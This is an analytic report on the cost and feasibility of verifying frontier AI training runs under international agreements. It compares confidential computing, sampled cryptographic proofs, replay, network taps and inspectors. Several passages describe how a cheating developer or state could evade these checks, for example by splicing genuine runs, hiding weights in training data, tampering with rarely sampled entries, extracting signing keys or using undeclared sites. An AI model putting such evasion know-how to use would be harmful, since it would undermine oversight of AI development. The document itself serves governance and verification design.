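Nobody appears to have published a benchmark of training across several servers with GPUs in confidential mode. Normally, a network card reads GPU memory directly. Asad and Grunseid explain that confidential mode blocks this, so data must go through the CPUs at both ends, over encrypted links that carry about 10 gigabytes per second per GPU. In the Llama run, each GPU exchanged about 19 gigabytes of weights and gradients per step. At 10 gigabytes per second, this exchange would take 1.9 seconds instead of 0.4, which would lengthen a six-second step by a quarter if none of it overlapped with computation.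 TDISP, a new standard for secure devices, could restore direct access, but it needs hardware and drivers that were not yet available for the system Asad and Grunseid tested.

### Start-up and attestation time

Producing a signed report takes about a second or less. *PAL\*M* (Chantasantitam, Caulfield and colleagues, 2026) measured 0.8 to 1.1 seconds for the processor and an H100 together. *Proof of Cloud* (2025) gives 0.05 seconds for a processor report on Google Cloud and 1.1 seconds on the researchers' own server. If training stopped for one second every hour while the servers produced their reports, the run would slow down by about 0.03 percent.

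Checking a complete system at the start takes longer. *Trusted AI Agents in the Cloud* (2025) gives 8.3 seconds for attesting the platform and 15.6 seconds for attesting the model, though the server can reuse both attestation reports. In the same tests, an ordinary virtual machine booted in about 6.5 seconds, and the published speed-ups imply that a confidential one took about 18 seconds.

Loading a model can take much longer than any of this. Yin and Wang took 287 seconds to load a 120-billion-parameter model onto a B300 GPU in confidential-computing mode with standard software. A loader that copied data through several secure channels at once reduced this to 8.4 seconds.

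### Binding the report to weights, data and outputs

A basic attestation report identifies the software but not the weights it loaded or the text it produced. To cover these, the attested program must hash them itself and put the hashes in the report. *Laminator* (2024) found that producing the report takes roughly constant time, while hashing time depends on the size of the inputs and outputs.

For inference, the weights need hashing only once. *Trusted Model Environment for Private Semantic Computations* (2026) describes a system that hashes them at start-up and then, for each reply, signs a statement linking this hash to the prompt, system instructions and output. In *Trusted AI Agents in the Cloud*, attesting a user's input and output takes about 0.2 seconds.

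Training data is harder to attest because it often stays on a disk that the Prover controls. If the program hashed the whole dataset at the start, the Prover could swap records before the program used them. Chantasantitam and colleagues therefore hash each record, together with its position in the dataset, when the program reads it. They turn each hash into a large number and multiply the numbers modulo a prime. The product doesn't depend on the order of the numbers, so the program can read the records in random order and still get the expected value.

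Calculating statistics on a text collection took 74 percent longer with this method. The paper reports 42.5 percent because it divides the added time by the new total. When the whole collection fit in protected memory, one ordinary hash took three seconds of a job that lasted more than five hours. Chantasantitam and colleagues report an overhead of under 11 percent for common operations, compared with a machine already running in protected mode.

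Training requires so much computation per record that even the slower method should add almost nothing. At the reported rate of about 0.3 milliseconds per record, hashing the 1.9 billion sequences in the Llama run would take around 170 hours in total, or five minutes on each of 2,048 servers.

### What the Verifier has to trust

A slowdown of a few percent is far smaller than the overhead of a proof, but the guarantee depends on the security of the chips and keys of NVIDIA and the processor's maker. Someone also has to inspect the attested program, since a correct hash doesn't show that the software does what it should. Yin and Wang also found that a customer using the B300 can't verify the software that controls the switches between GPUs.

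Confidential computing mainly protects a cloud customer from the owner of the server. Under an international agreement, the Prover would own the servers and could open them in private. Chantasantitam and colleagues exclude physical attacks, such as tapping memory connections or swapping GPUs, and leave side-channel leaks to other defenses. Published attacks have shown that side channels and physical access can compromise the secrets this hardware relies on. A Prover who extracted a signing key could produce valid reports for computations that never took place.

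One option is to put a separate security processor beside the AI chip, in an enclosure that destroys the chip if someone tampers with it. Scher and Thiergart estimated in November 2024 that one version could probably be designed and tested in under two years, then added to existing chips. Manufacturing and installing it would take more time. They suggest that inspectors with physical access could often substitute for technical safeguards until then.

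Rival states could also agree on a chip design that both have examined. Baker and colleagues propose open, thoroughly vetted designs for secure boot (which lets only approved software start), confidential computing and on-chip tamper protection, which chip makers would adopt. The states would also need a way to scan finished chips and confirm that they match the design. Baker and colleagues list all of this as open research and give no date in their summary of the challenges. It would presumably take longer than adding an enclosure, because the design has to be built into a new generation of chips.

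### From one server to a months-long run

Restarting after failures would add some overhead in a large cluster. At the failure rate of the 504-GPU run in *From Detection to Recovery*, a cluster of 16,384 GPUs would stop about every 1.7 hours. If booting, attestation and setting up the GPU links added 40 seconds to each restart, the run would lose about 0.6 percent of its time. But no one has tested thousands of servers restarting together, or what happens if a few of them fail attestation.

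Short tests can also miss problems that build up over time. Asad and Grunseid found that earlier programs could leave a confidential GPU in a faulty state that slowed it. One test showed a loss of 16 percent instead of the true 2 percent, so they rebooted before every measurement. An operator couldn't reboot freely during a long run, and diagnosing a slow GPU would be harder because confidential mode disables the usual tools for timing its work.

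Those restrictions could also complicate replay. Some programs choose among GPU kernels by timing them, and Asad and Grunseid had to replace the timer because its readings were unreliable in confidential mode. A different kernel can change the final bits. To combine attestation with exact replay, a Verifier would have to fix the choice of kernels in advance. None of these benchmarks tested whether confidential and normal runs produce identical weights.

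## Designs for verifying a whole frontier run, costed on paper

No published work appears to describe a frontier training run verified from end to end, so the available cost figures are estimates. The most detailed come from Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues, whose design combines exact determinism, hashing during the run, a recording of network traffic and proofs of a random sample of the computation. They estimate that verifying a run the size of Llama 3.1 405B's would cost 2 to 10 percent of a $100 million training budget. They think a deployable proof of concept is about three years away, which would mean mid-2029.

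*How to Catch a GPU* (2026) compares eight proposals for international AI agreements, four of which include cryptographic proofs of training.

### From a private specification to a sampled proof

Before training, the Prover writes a machine-readable specification of one training step. It lists every operation with its dimensions, number format and order of additions, as well as the communication between GPUs and the rule for choosing each batch. The Prover then publishes a single hash of the specification, the dataset and the starting weights. The specification stays private, and outsiders can infer only the number of layers and the model's approximate size. *A Framework for Cryptographic Verifiability of End-to-End AI Pipelines* (2025) notes that earlier proofs of training reveal the training procedure, because it is part of the public statement being proved.

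The Verifier picks random training examples, and the Prover proves one step on them from the starting weights. This ties the published hash to a program that runs. During training, the Prover publishes Merkle roots for six tensors per layer at every step and links them into a chain. Meanwhile, taps or network cards record the traffic between servers. The Verifier commits to a random seed in advance but reveals it only after signing the end of the chain. The seed determines which steps, layers and matrix entries the Prover must prove.

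The Prover answers a challenge by repeating the selected computation on its own GPUs and feeding the results into a zero-knowledge virtual machine, which runs a program and proves that the program ran correctly. The program checks that the results match the published hashes and recomputes only the selected entries.

Unlike Sable or FlashProve, the virtual machine checks the floating-point arithmetic that the GPUs used, so the developer doesn't have to train in integers. It splits each number into sign, exponent and mantissa, and checks the rounding with equations. Multiplying two 16-bit numbers takes about 30 to 50 constraints and adding the product to a 32-bit total takes 40 to 60, so a multiply-add takes about 90. However, GPU designs differ in how they add and round, so each needs its own hand-built set of equations. If those equations differed from the chip in a single rounding rule,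 an honest Prover would fail the check.

### Checking 4,605 entries of a matrix

Multiplying the activations for 2,048 tokens by one 16,384 × 16,384 weight matrix gives 33.6 million output entries. Each entry is a sum of 16,384 products and takes about 1.5 million constraints to check, so checking them all would take 5 × 10¹³ constraints. Freivalds' shortcut doesn't work with rounded numbers, so Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues check 4,605 random entries instead. If 1 percent of the entries are false, the sample misses all of them with probability 0.99⁴⁶⁰⁵, or about 10⁻²⁰.

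They estimate that sampling makes the proof of a step about 82,000 times smaller. Counting three multiply-adds per parameter per token gives a factor of only about 8,600. Their figure for the unsampled work seems 25 times too high, though this does not affect their budget.

Attention gets only 500 samples, because the GPU never stores its intermediate values and the proof must recompute them for each sampled entry. The protection weakens quickly when fewer entries are false:

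| Share of entries that are false | Chance that 4,605 samples miss them | Chance that 500 samples miss them |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 10⁻²⁰ | 0.7% |
| 0.1% | 1% | 61% |
| 0.01% | 63% | 95% |
| One entry in 33.6 million | 99.99% | 99.999% |

Small changes to the weights could matter, and the Verifier would often miss them. A Prover who tampered with 0.01 percent of a matrix with 268 million weights, or about 27,000 weights, would escape detection 63 percent of the time, even if the Verifier happened to challenge the right matrix at the right step.

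Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues argue that the network record adds protection because it catches any deviation that changes what the servers send each other. It would expose a Prover who sent one value and committed to another. But if the Prover computes a false value, then both sends it and commits to it, the network record matches the commitment.

Their estimate for hashing inside the proof also looks too low. They count about six Merkle paths per sampled entry, but recomputing one entry requires a whole row of one matrix and a whole column of another. If the tree groups numbers by row, a row needs one path, but a column needs up to 16,384. At about 1,500 constraints per path, a column could need about 25 million constraints, compared with 1.5 million for the arithmetic. The backward pass uses the same matrices in the other direction, so the Prover would probably have to hash each one twice,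 once by rows and once by columns.

### What each proof costs

The Verifier can choose among challenges of different sizes. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues price an example mix for a run of 100,000 steps:

| Challenge | Time on 1,024 GPUs | Price each | Number | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One operation | 20 s | $12 | 10,000 | $120,000 |
| One layer, forward or backward | 1.8 min | $60 | 500 | $30,000 |
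| Six layers in a row | 11 min | $360 | 100 | $36,000 |
| Full step | 7 h | $14,000 | 10 | $140,000 |

The $326,000 total is about 0.33 percent of the training budget. But the "full step" covers only 2,048 tokens, while a step in the Llama run had 16 million. One H100 needs about 12 seconds to train on 2,048 tokens, and the proof takes about 26 million GPU-seconds, so the overhead ratio is around 2 million, even with sampling. The mix is affordable because its ten full proofs cover only about one in 760 million of the run's tokens.

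Covering the whole batch would raise the cost of one proof from $14,000 to about $3 million at the same rates, because each entry of a weight gradient would be a sum of 16 million products instead of 2,048. The Verifier could instead pick one of the batch's roughly 8,000 pieces at random, but it would almost always miss a single false piece.

At the training rate extrapolated from Sable, an integer proof of every operation for 2,048 tokens would take about 20 GPU-minutes, compared with more than 7,000 GPU-hours for the sampled floating-point proof. Part of this gap arises because Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues assume a GPU proves a million constraints per second, a rate typical of general-purpose virtual machines. Sable commits to about four billion values per second. Constraints and committed values are not equivalent units, but a purpose-built prover could probably run much faster than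 they assume.

Their security estimate is for a different audit from the one they price. It gives a Prover who falsifies 1 percent of the steps about a 1 in 23,000 chance of escaping detection, but it assumes 1,000 sampled steps. The ten full proofs they budget for would miss that Prover 90 percent of the time. Elsewhere they price 500 to 1,000 random challenges at $7 million to $14 million, a cost the budget leaves out. The 10,000 small challenges help if every matrix product in each false step is wrong. If only one of the roughly 2,600 products in each false step is wrong, all 10,000 together have about a 4 percent chance of finding one.

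*A Framework for Cryptographic Verifiability of End-to-End AI Pipelines* describes two systems older than this design, zkMLaaS and VeriML, that also prove only randomly chosen parts of training.

### Enforcing a limit on computing power

The design is much cheaper when the Verifier only needs to know whether the run stayed below a computing limit. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues put this at $15,000 to $25,000, because each way of hiding extra computation leaves its own evidence:

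- A wider model has larger weight matrices, so its Merkle trees don't have the declared shape.
- A deeper model produces gradients that don't match the declared layers.
- Extra steps produce extra exchanges between servers, which the taps count.
- Extra training data is missing from the committed dataset.

If a Prover secretly trains on twice the declared data, half of the steps use examples outside the commitment, and seven random checks have a 99 percent chance of finding one. With 10 percent extra data, the Verifier needs 49 checks for the same probability. This is the strongest part of the proposal, because only large violations of a computing limit matter, and a few random checks are likely to catch them.

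The Prover can also commit in advance to other limits, such as no reinforcement learning or a cap on the share of data that a public classifier flags. Proofs of such claims are what Xia and colleagues call training audits, which certify a property of the training instead of every operation. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues expect that checking rules about data content will take far more samples than checking a limit on computing, because the Prover can hide forbidden material in the committed dataset.

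### How much of the budget rests on measurement

| Item | Share of training cost | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Exact determinism | 1.6–8.2% | Measured on a 7-billion-parameter model and eight GPUs, then extrapolated |
| Hashing during training | 0.5–1.5% | Target for optimized code; a test program measured 1.6–3.3% |
| Storing the last 100 sets of weights | Under 0.1% | Calculated from storage prices |
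| Proofs | 0.33% | Assumed proving speed, constraint count and mix of challenges |
| Network taps | Not included | Assumed not to slow training |

Only the determinism figure comes directly from a measurement, and it leaves out the 6 to 10 percent that tensor parallelism might add. Including that and the measured hashing time would raise the upper end of the training-side overhead from 10 to about 21 percent. The constraint count matters less, because Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues' range of 50 to 150 constraints per multiply-add would change the price of a proof by less than a factor of two.

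The taps could be a significant expense. The Llama cluster would need about 8,000 of them, so every $1,000 in the price of a tap adds about $8 million, though the owner could reuse them for later runs. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes another way to record everything that enters and leaves a cluster. The Verifier would still have to check that the record matched the declared computation.

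### The missing proof of backpropagation

Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues list thirteen open problems and call three of them critical. Two of the three are engineering tasks: developing a deterministic attention program that slows the backward pass by less than 5 percent, and developing a fixed way to match network traffic to the numbers in the model.

The third is riskier because nobody has proved backpropagation in native floating-point arithmetic for a transformer with even a million parameters. zkDL proved full updates to a network of 10 million parameters, but in integer arithmetic. The target is a proof for a million-parameter transformer whose gradients match the GPU's bit for bit, and Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues say that a fundamental obstacle here would force them to redesign the protocol. Scaling from there to 405 billion parameters is a smaller step than the parameter counts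 suggest, because with a fixed number of samples the proof grows with the width and number of layers, not with the total number of weights. Still, a three-year schedule is optimistic because the system's central component does not exist yet.

Developers would also need software to convert their training code into the specification. An error in that software would cause an honest Prover's proof to fail but would not let a dishonest Prover pass.

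### Replay and layered monitoring at the same scale

On a cluster that both sides trust, replaying one step of the Llama run takes 27 GPU-hours, or about $67, and checks every number for all 16 million tokens. The $14,000 proof checks only a sample of the numbers for 2,048 tokens. Both methods need deterministic training, which adds the same overhead to each. The proof costs more but keeps the weights secret, because they never leave the Prover's machines. If governments can agree on a trusted cluster, replay is the better value.

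Replay also needs a simpler record. In *OVIG* (2026), a design for sampled replay, the provider publishes two Merkle roots after training, one for the final model and one for all the saved states.

Baker and colleagues propose a scheme with six largely independent layers: security features in the chips, network taps, analog sensors such as power meters, whistleblower programs, interviews with staff, and national intelligence. They do not give a total price. Any one layer, fully implemented, could in principle verify compliance, so the price depends on how much redundancy states want. The chip layer could be the most expensive. Replacing 4 million insecure H100s at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion. Replacing the 16,384 GPUs in Meta's cluster at that price would cost about $490 million, nearly five times the training budget that Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues assume, though the new chips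 would serve many runs. Whistleblower programs and interviews need no new hardware, but they may not work, because a government might recruit loyal staff and tell each of them very little.

Baker and colleagues also describe attacks that random replay is poor at detecting. A Prover could join parts of two genuine runs, so that only the transition between them is false. To catch this, they recommend checking the entire record with tests that need little compute, such as looking for sudden jumps in the size of the weight changes. A Prover could also submit "training" code that overwrites the weights with values hidden in the data, and replaying that code would reproduce the declared result. The private specification offers some protection against this, because the proof program rejects any operation outside a fixed list.

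### Why 500,000 times and a few percent can both be right

The published figures answer different questions:

| Figure | What it covers | Share of the work proved | Where the cost falls |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500,000 times | Proving training, as estimated in 2025 | All of it | Prover's proving machines |
| 72–94 times | FlashProve's proof of inference on an integer model | All of one request | Provider's proving machines |
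| About 97 times | Training in integers, extrapolated from Sable | All of it | Prover's proving machines |
| 2–10% | Determinism and hashing | None; it only makes later checks possible | Training cluster |
| 0.33% | Sampled floating-point operations | Ten small proofs and about 10,600 smaller checks | Prover's proving machines |

The method of Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues has an overhead ratio of about 2 million for the tokens it covers, so it would have a higher overhead than the 2025 estimate of 500,000 if it were applied to the whole run. They describe their overhead as about five orders of magnitude below that estimate, which is misleading because most of the reduction comes from proving less.

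Proving even a small sample of steps is practical only with a fast prover. If proving a step takes 500,000 times as much computation as running it, proofs of 299 of the 975,000 steps would take 153 times as much computation as the whole run. At a ratio of 80, they would take only 2.5 percent of the run's computation, plus the overhead of determinism and hashing. An estimate of "a few percent" is therefore defensible for a sampled audit with a fast prover, but nobody has shown that a prover for training can reach a ratio near 80.

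### Mixture-of-experts models

Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues designed their protocol for dense models, but several of the largest open models are mixtures of experts. Kimi K2, for example, has about a trillion parameters and uses 32 billion per token. The specification fixes every operation of a dense model in advance, whereas a mixture of experts selects during the run which experts process each token. The Prover would have to commit to these choices at every step and prove that the chosen experts had the highest scores. The network record would also be harder to interpret, because the traffic depends on the choices.

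The proofs themselves need not take more computation for Kimi K2 than for Llama 3.1 405B. Kimi K2 sends each token through eight experts with an inner width of 2,048 each, or 16,384 in total, while the corresponding part of Llama has an inner width of 53,248. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues give no estimate because they have not decided how to sample the experts.

Exact replay needs no new protocol for mixture-of-experts models. If replay only has to match the record within a tolerance, a tiny rounding difference could change which of two nearly equal scores is higher and send a token to a different expert. An honest replay could then deviate sharply from the record.

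### Reinforcement learning

Most of the designs assume that the training data exists before the run. *OVIG*, for example, relies on a batch schedule that both sides can reconstruct before training starts. In reinforcement learning, the model generates text during the run, a reward function scores it, and the developer trains the model on the result. Baker and colleagues regard a random data order as a powerful defense against forged records, but online reinforcement learning cannot use it because each batch depends on the current model.

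Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues would extend their protocol by recording the random seed for every generated text and proving that the model would have produced that text. A reward based on fixed rules, such as whether a program passes its tests, can go into the specification. If the reward comes from another trained model, that model's training must be verified too. They recommend starting with rule-based rewards for mathematics and code. If the model uses outside tools, such as web search, the Prover would also have to save the tools' outputs, because a seed can't reproduce them.

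Determinism would probably slow the run more than it slows pre-training. SGLang's deterministic mode took 34 percent longer to generate text. If generation used 70 percent of the GPU time, this alone would lengthen the run by 24 percent. A provider could avoid the slowdown by accepting a statistical check of the generated text, which gives weaker guarantees.

A computing limit would also need a new definition. Generating a token takes about 2N operations and training on one takes 6N. If the model generates ten tokens for every one it trains on, generation accounts for 77 percent of the computation, but the specification describes only the training step. Tap counts would not show how much computation generation used, because generation does not produce a fixed number of exchanges between servers for each training step.

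### Training across several sites

The network record works only if the Verifier can observe every link between servers. When a run spans several data centers, different companies or governments may control parts of the network. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues list two problems as unsolved: how to combine records from sites with different clocks and delays, and what to do if one site submits false records. If the sites exchange updates only occasionally to save bandwidth, the Verifier can no longer determine the number of steps by counting exchanges.

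Replay can handle several declared sites if the transcript records the order in which they combined their gradients. Undeclared sites are a bigger problem for every design. A cluster of 5,000 H100s running at Meta's speed would need about seven months for the Llama run, but four working together could finish in under two months if the links between them caused no delays. Scher and Thiergart therefore think that inspectors may have to monitor even fairly small data centers. They consider tracking chips from the factory onward more reliable than searching for secret sites, because the supply chain is narrow and many scattered data centers can act as one.

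## How much verification cost an agreement could bear

Whether verification can take up 2 to 10 percent of a training budget depends on what a developer or government must give up. A slower training run delays the model. Chips reserved for audits can't train models or serve customers. Equipment and inspectors require public money, and slow detection gives a cheater time to use a forbidden model. An agreement can allow more of one of these burdens than another, so a single percentage is a poor guide to what states would accept.

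### Figures that researchers have proposed

Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues give the clearest limit. They want the slowdown of the run to be "economically rational at frontier cost", which they take to mean a single-digit percentage rather than a factor of two. They don't derive this limit, and a developer that would reject a twofold slowdown might still accept one of 20 or 30 percent. Their own estimate reaches the top of the single-digit range, and less favorable assumptions could double it. There is some evidence that developers accept a small slowdown voluntarily. ByteDance appears to train deterministically on thousands of GPUs, presumably because reproducible runs are easier to debug.

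Shavit argues that developers would comply much more readily with an overhead of 1 percent than with one of 20 percent, even if governments could force them to accept either. This is surely right, but Shavit doesn't say where between 1 and 20 percent resistance becomes serious. Shavit also warns that the strictest verification may make states less likely to comply. That claim has better support because it rests on Andrew Reddie's 2019 study of arms control, but the study concerns weapons, not a commercial technology.

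Baker and colleagues consider a much larger expense. They estimate that replacing millions of insecure chips could cost $120 billion, and describe this as a major effort that may still be feasible over a longer period, after states have begun with methods that are ready sooner. They also note that using one power sensor per server rack instead of one per chip would save money, if the Verifier accepts a larger margin of error.

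For Scher and Thiergart, the main burden of verification is giving inspectors access. Inspectors could start counting chips and installing cameras immediately, while chips that report their own location need new or modified hardware with better security. A government can therefore save years of research by letting foreign inspectors into its data centers. Scher and Thiergart assume substantial political will and concede that this access may be politically hard to get. *How to Catch a GPU* assesses technical feasibility but not legal, commercial or sovereignty frictions, so a mechanism that rates well there could still be unacceptable.

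Verification now adds almost no overhead, so even the 1 percent that some proposals would require would be a new burden. The EU's AI Act sets a threshold of about 10²⁵ operations for models with systemic risk, and a US executive order used 10²⁶ until its revocation in 2025. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues note that both relied on developers to report their own computing.

### Converting overhead into lost time

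For a developer in a race, the time lost may matter more than the money. Suppose the computing power used for the largest training runs grows fivefold a year, roughly the rate that the research institute Epoch AI has estimated. If verification multiplies the computation a run needs by k, the developer must wait until its capacity has grown by the same factor, which takes

ln k / ln 5 years.

For a 5 percent overhead, k is 1.05 and the wait is 0.03 years, or 11 days. The developer can instead start immediately and let the run take longer. The table compares the two options for the 67-day Llama run.

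| Computation needed | Extra time if the run is longer | Wait if capacity grows fivefold a year | Wait if capacity doubles each year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% more | 16 hours | 2 days | 5 days |
| 5% more | 3 days | 11 days | 26 days |
| 10% more | 7 days | 22 days | 50 days |
| 20% more | 13 days | 41 days | 96 days |
| Twice as much | 67 days | 5 months | 1 year |
| 80 times as much | 14.5 years | 2.7 years | 6.3 years |

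Running for longer delays a developer less than waiting for more chips, unless the overhead exceeds a factor of about eight. A single-digit percentage overhead would therefore delay the developer by days, and a factor of two by at least two months.

These figures apply only when the extra work occupies the training chips. Proving an entire $65 million run on other machines would avoid the delay, but at a ratio of 80 it would cost $5.2 billion.

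The conversion also treats computing power as the only source of progress. If better algorithms tripled the value of each operation every year, a 5 percent overhead would delay a developer by 7 days instead of 11, and a factor of 80 would delay it by 1.6 years. Because the delay grows with the logarithm of the overhead, very large ratios can seem misleadingly small. The old estimate of 500,000 converts to a delay of eight years, but only if computing power grows 500,000-fold in that time.

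A constant overhead produces a constant lag. A country that loses 5 percent of its training compute every year stays 11 days behind where it would have been, rather than falling another 11 days behind each year. That lag seems tolerable unless a rival outside the agreement is almost level. The lag grows if verification takes up a larger share of compute, for instance because larger clusters have to pause more often.

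### Pauses and audit capacity

Each chip must pause briefly while its firmware records the weights. Shavit counts these pauses as one of three ongoing overheads, along with storing the transcript and repeating parts of the run. If each chip recorded its weights every ten days, some chip in a cluster of 16,384 would pause every 53 seconds on average. Training chips work in step, so one paused chip may hold up all the others. If each pause stopped the whole run for a second, the run would lose 1.9 percent of its time. With 100,000 chips, a pause would come every 9 seconds on average, and the loss would be about 12 percent.

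The firmware would therefore have to finish in much less than a second on a large cluster, or the chips would have to save their weights less often. Shavit suggests that a server trusted by the Verifier could coordinate fewer snapshots, but the Prover might swap the weights before passing on the server's signal.

Shavit expects all three costs to grow in proportion to the computing power a run uses. For random audits this is probably too pessimistic, because the number of draws needed doesn't grow with the length of the run.

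The capacity reserved for such an audit can be modest. A trusted cluster of 256 H100s, large enough to replay 299 single steps of the Llama run, would cost $7.7 million at $30,000 per chip, or 1.6 percent of the price of the GPUs in Meta's cluster. Several developers could share the trusted cluster. The reserved capacity becomes a serious burden mainly if the Verifier insists on replaying long segments or catching very rare violations.

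### How long a violation may go unnoticed

Shavit's worked example gives inspectors a 90 percent chance of finding a forbidden run within 30 days of its end. Shavit assumes both numbers and doesn't argue that a government would find them sufficient. Thirty days may be too long, because once a forbidden model exists, its owner can copy the weights undetectably and run them on consumer GPUs.

Faster detection requires more inspections. In Shavit's formula for the number of chips that inspectors must check each year, the detection deadline matters only through the chance that a chip has saved its weights in time. That chance is 95 percent for a 30-day deadline and 50 percent for a 7-day deadline, so the shorter deadline requires 1.9 times as many inspections. The alternative is to save snapshots more often, which lengthens the training run.

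The formula guarantees detection only for runs at least twice as large as the size the inspectors look for. Shavit considers this acceptable because a violation of less than twice the limit may bring little extra capability. To guarantee detection of runs at the limit itself, the Verifier must look for runs half as large as the limit, which doubles the number of inspections. To catch a forbidden run about halfway through, it must look for runs a quarter as large as the limit, which takes four times the original number.

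Prompt inspections save money on storage, because the Prover must keep its checkpoints until the Verifier has examined them. Keeping the Llama run's checkpoints for a month instead of a year would cut the storage bill from about $5.4 million to $450,000.

False alarms could easily outweigh these savings. When evidence is ambiguous, Baker and colleagues suggest that a Verifier could first ask for clarification, then investigate, and eventually demand that a cluster pause. A mistaken one-week pause of Meta's cluster would waste 2.8 million GPU-hours, worth $6.9 million. It would also lengthen the run by a tenth, which would use up the entire single-digit budget that Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues propose.

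### Inspectors and equipment

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which checks that states don't divert nuclear material to weapons, is the usual precedent. It had 280 active inspectors in 2021. Shavit calculates that about 232 inspectors could monitor 10 million AI chips, each three times as fast as an H100, and find a run of 10²⁵ operations anywhere in the world.

The number of inspectors needed depends strongly on the limit. The next table assumes 10 million chips as fast as an H100 and 1,000 inspections per inspector each year. The inspection count in the Llama row comes from Shavit's formula, and the other counts are Shavit's own.

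| Smallest run to detect | Operations | Inspections per year | Inspectors |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 3.1 × 10²³ | 2.4 million | 2,430 |
| PaLM | 2.6 × 10²⁴ | 299,000 | 299 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 3.8 × 10²⁵ | 20,000 | 20 |
| Projected model with a trillion parameters | 1.3 × 10²⁶ | 6,000 | 6 |

Monitoring the largest runs costs little by the table's estimates, but enforcing a fixed limit would require more inspectors every year as the world's stock of chips grows. Better algorithms would further increase the number of inspectors needed, because smaller runs would become as dangerous as today's large ones.

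The assumption that each inspector can check 1,000 chips a year is also untested. An inspector would have to inspect four or five chips every working day, checking each one's serial number, reading its log and looking for tampering. Shavit thinks this is plausible if owners bring the chips to a central site. If each inspector checked only one chip per working day, verification would require about 1,050 inspectors instead of 232, almost four times as many as the IAEA has.

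Even that would cost little compared with the hardware. If we assume that each inspector costs $500,000 a year, including travel and support staff, 232 inspectors would cost $116 million a year and 1,050 would cost $525 million. Ten million chips at $30,000 each cost $300 billion, so the larger inspectorate would cost less than 0.2 percent of that each year. Replacing 4 million insecure chips would cost $120 billion, about a thousand times the annual cost of the smaller inspectorate.

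Other treaties suggest that states resist intrusion more than expense. The Chemical Weapons Convention has routine inspections of declared facilities and lets members request a challenge inspection of a suspect site, but according to Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues, no member has ever requested one. The Biological Weapons Convention has had no verification regime since it came into force in 1975.

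In financial regulation, by contrast, offenders pay much of the cost of enforcement. Baker and colleagues report that the US Securities and Exchange Commission awarded $600 million to whistleblowers in 2023. Since awards are 10 to 30 percent of the fines, this implies fines of $2 billion to $6 billion. Governments could likewise fine companies that break domestic AI rules to fund enforcement, but no international body could easily collect such fines from a major power.

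Research spending gives a rough idea of what people have been willing to pay so far. Baker and colleagues list $4.1 million in 2024 grants for secure processors that monitor AI chips, and funding announced in 2025, expected to total $2 million to $10 million, for a wider group of hardware mechanisms. The 2024 grants equal the cost of slowing a single $65 million run by about 6 percent.

### Whether tolerance is fixed

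A verification overhead that seems unbearable in a commercial race might seem trivial after a disaster. Baker and colleagues cite the responses to the attacks of 11 September 2001 and to the Cuban Missile Crisis as evidence that severe threats can lead rivals to cooperate deeply and fairly quickly. These examples are persuasive about political will but less so about verification, because a crisis can't make an unfinished technology work. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues, for instance, expect custom verification chips to take six to ten years. A government acting in an emergency would probably have to rely on inspectors, interviews and cameras, and grant the access they require.

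Competitors should also tolerate a higher verification cost if they all bear it equally. If every competitor loses 5 percent, their ranking stays the same. Shavit points to the START treaties, under which Russia accepted random American inspections of its missiles in return for certainty that the United States was keeping to the same limits. But even when everyone loses the same percentage, other burdens can differ. The cost of adapting software, for example, is largely fixed, so it weighs more on small developers. Shavit would exempt some chips used for education and small-scale research because the overhead would be prohibitive. If an agreement requires chips with particular security features, the country that makes them gains sales and influence.

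If the aim is to slow development, the delay caused by verification is a benefit. Baker and colleagues mention slowing the growth of computing power as a costly way to gain time for building defenses. However, verification overhead is a wasteful way to slow development, because it uses chips and electricity, while a direct limit on training could achieve the same delay without them.

A direct limit could even make verification less of a burden by leaving chips idle that could do the work. Suppose a country may use only half of its AI chips for training and has no other use for the rest. At a ratio of 80, the idle half could prove 1.25 percent of the training, about 40 times the share that 299 steps make up of the Llama run. The owner would prefer to rent those chips out or use them to serve customers, so they would be idle only if demand is weak or the agreement also restricts inference.

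Commercial pressure, however, reduces the overhead an agreement could impose. Baker and colleagues wrote in 2025 that AI companies had rushed product releases and fallen short of their safety commitments, and that lawmakers in both the United States and China seemed to be retreating from stricter rules for fear of falling behind. Some governments may also see no need for an agreement. Scher and Thiergart acknowledge that the United States might control frontier development through domestic regulation for a while, if export controls and strong security preserve its lead. A government that expects this to work has little reason to accept even a 1 percent overhead.

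Companies shut out of foreign markets may be more willing to bear the cost of verification. Shavit and Baker's team both argue that verifying how chips are used could replace some blanket export bans. A manufacturer barred from selling a $30,000 chip would gain from selling it with $1,500 of verification equipment, even if the manufacturer paid for the equipment. This is probably the strongest commercial argument for verification, though it depends on the exporting government trusting the checks.

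The gain from defecting has more bearing on how good detection must be than on how low the overhead must be. A state that secretly trains a forbidden model does so to get the model, not to save the 5 percent overhead. Shavit assumes that such a state might pay double the cost of the training run to escape detection. Cutting the overhead from 10 to 5 percent would hardly reduce the temptation to defect, but a higher chance of detection could. A lower overhead mainly makes it easier for states to join the agreement and stay in it.

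This favors routine checks that need little computation, with more demanding ones reserved for suspicious cases. Shavit recommends looking for tests that establish only a few properties of a run and trigger a closer examination when something looks wrong. Governments could also start by letting the Verifier monitor some of their chips, then add more under pressure or in return for benefits. Existing treaties have developed in a similar way. The Montreal Protocol on ozone-depleting substances began with national reporting in 1987 and added a non-compliance procedure in 1992, and the IAEA gained environmental sampling under a 1997 protocol, decades after its first inspections.
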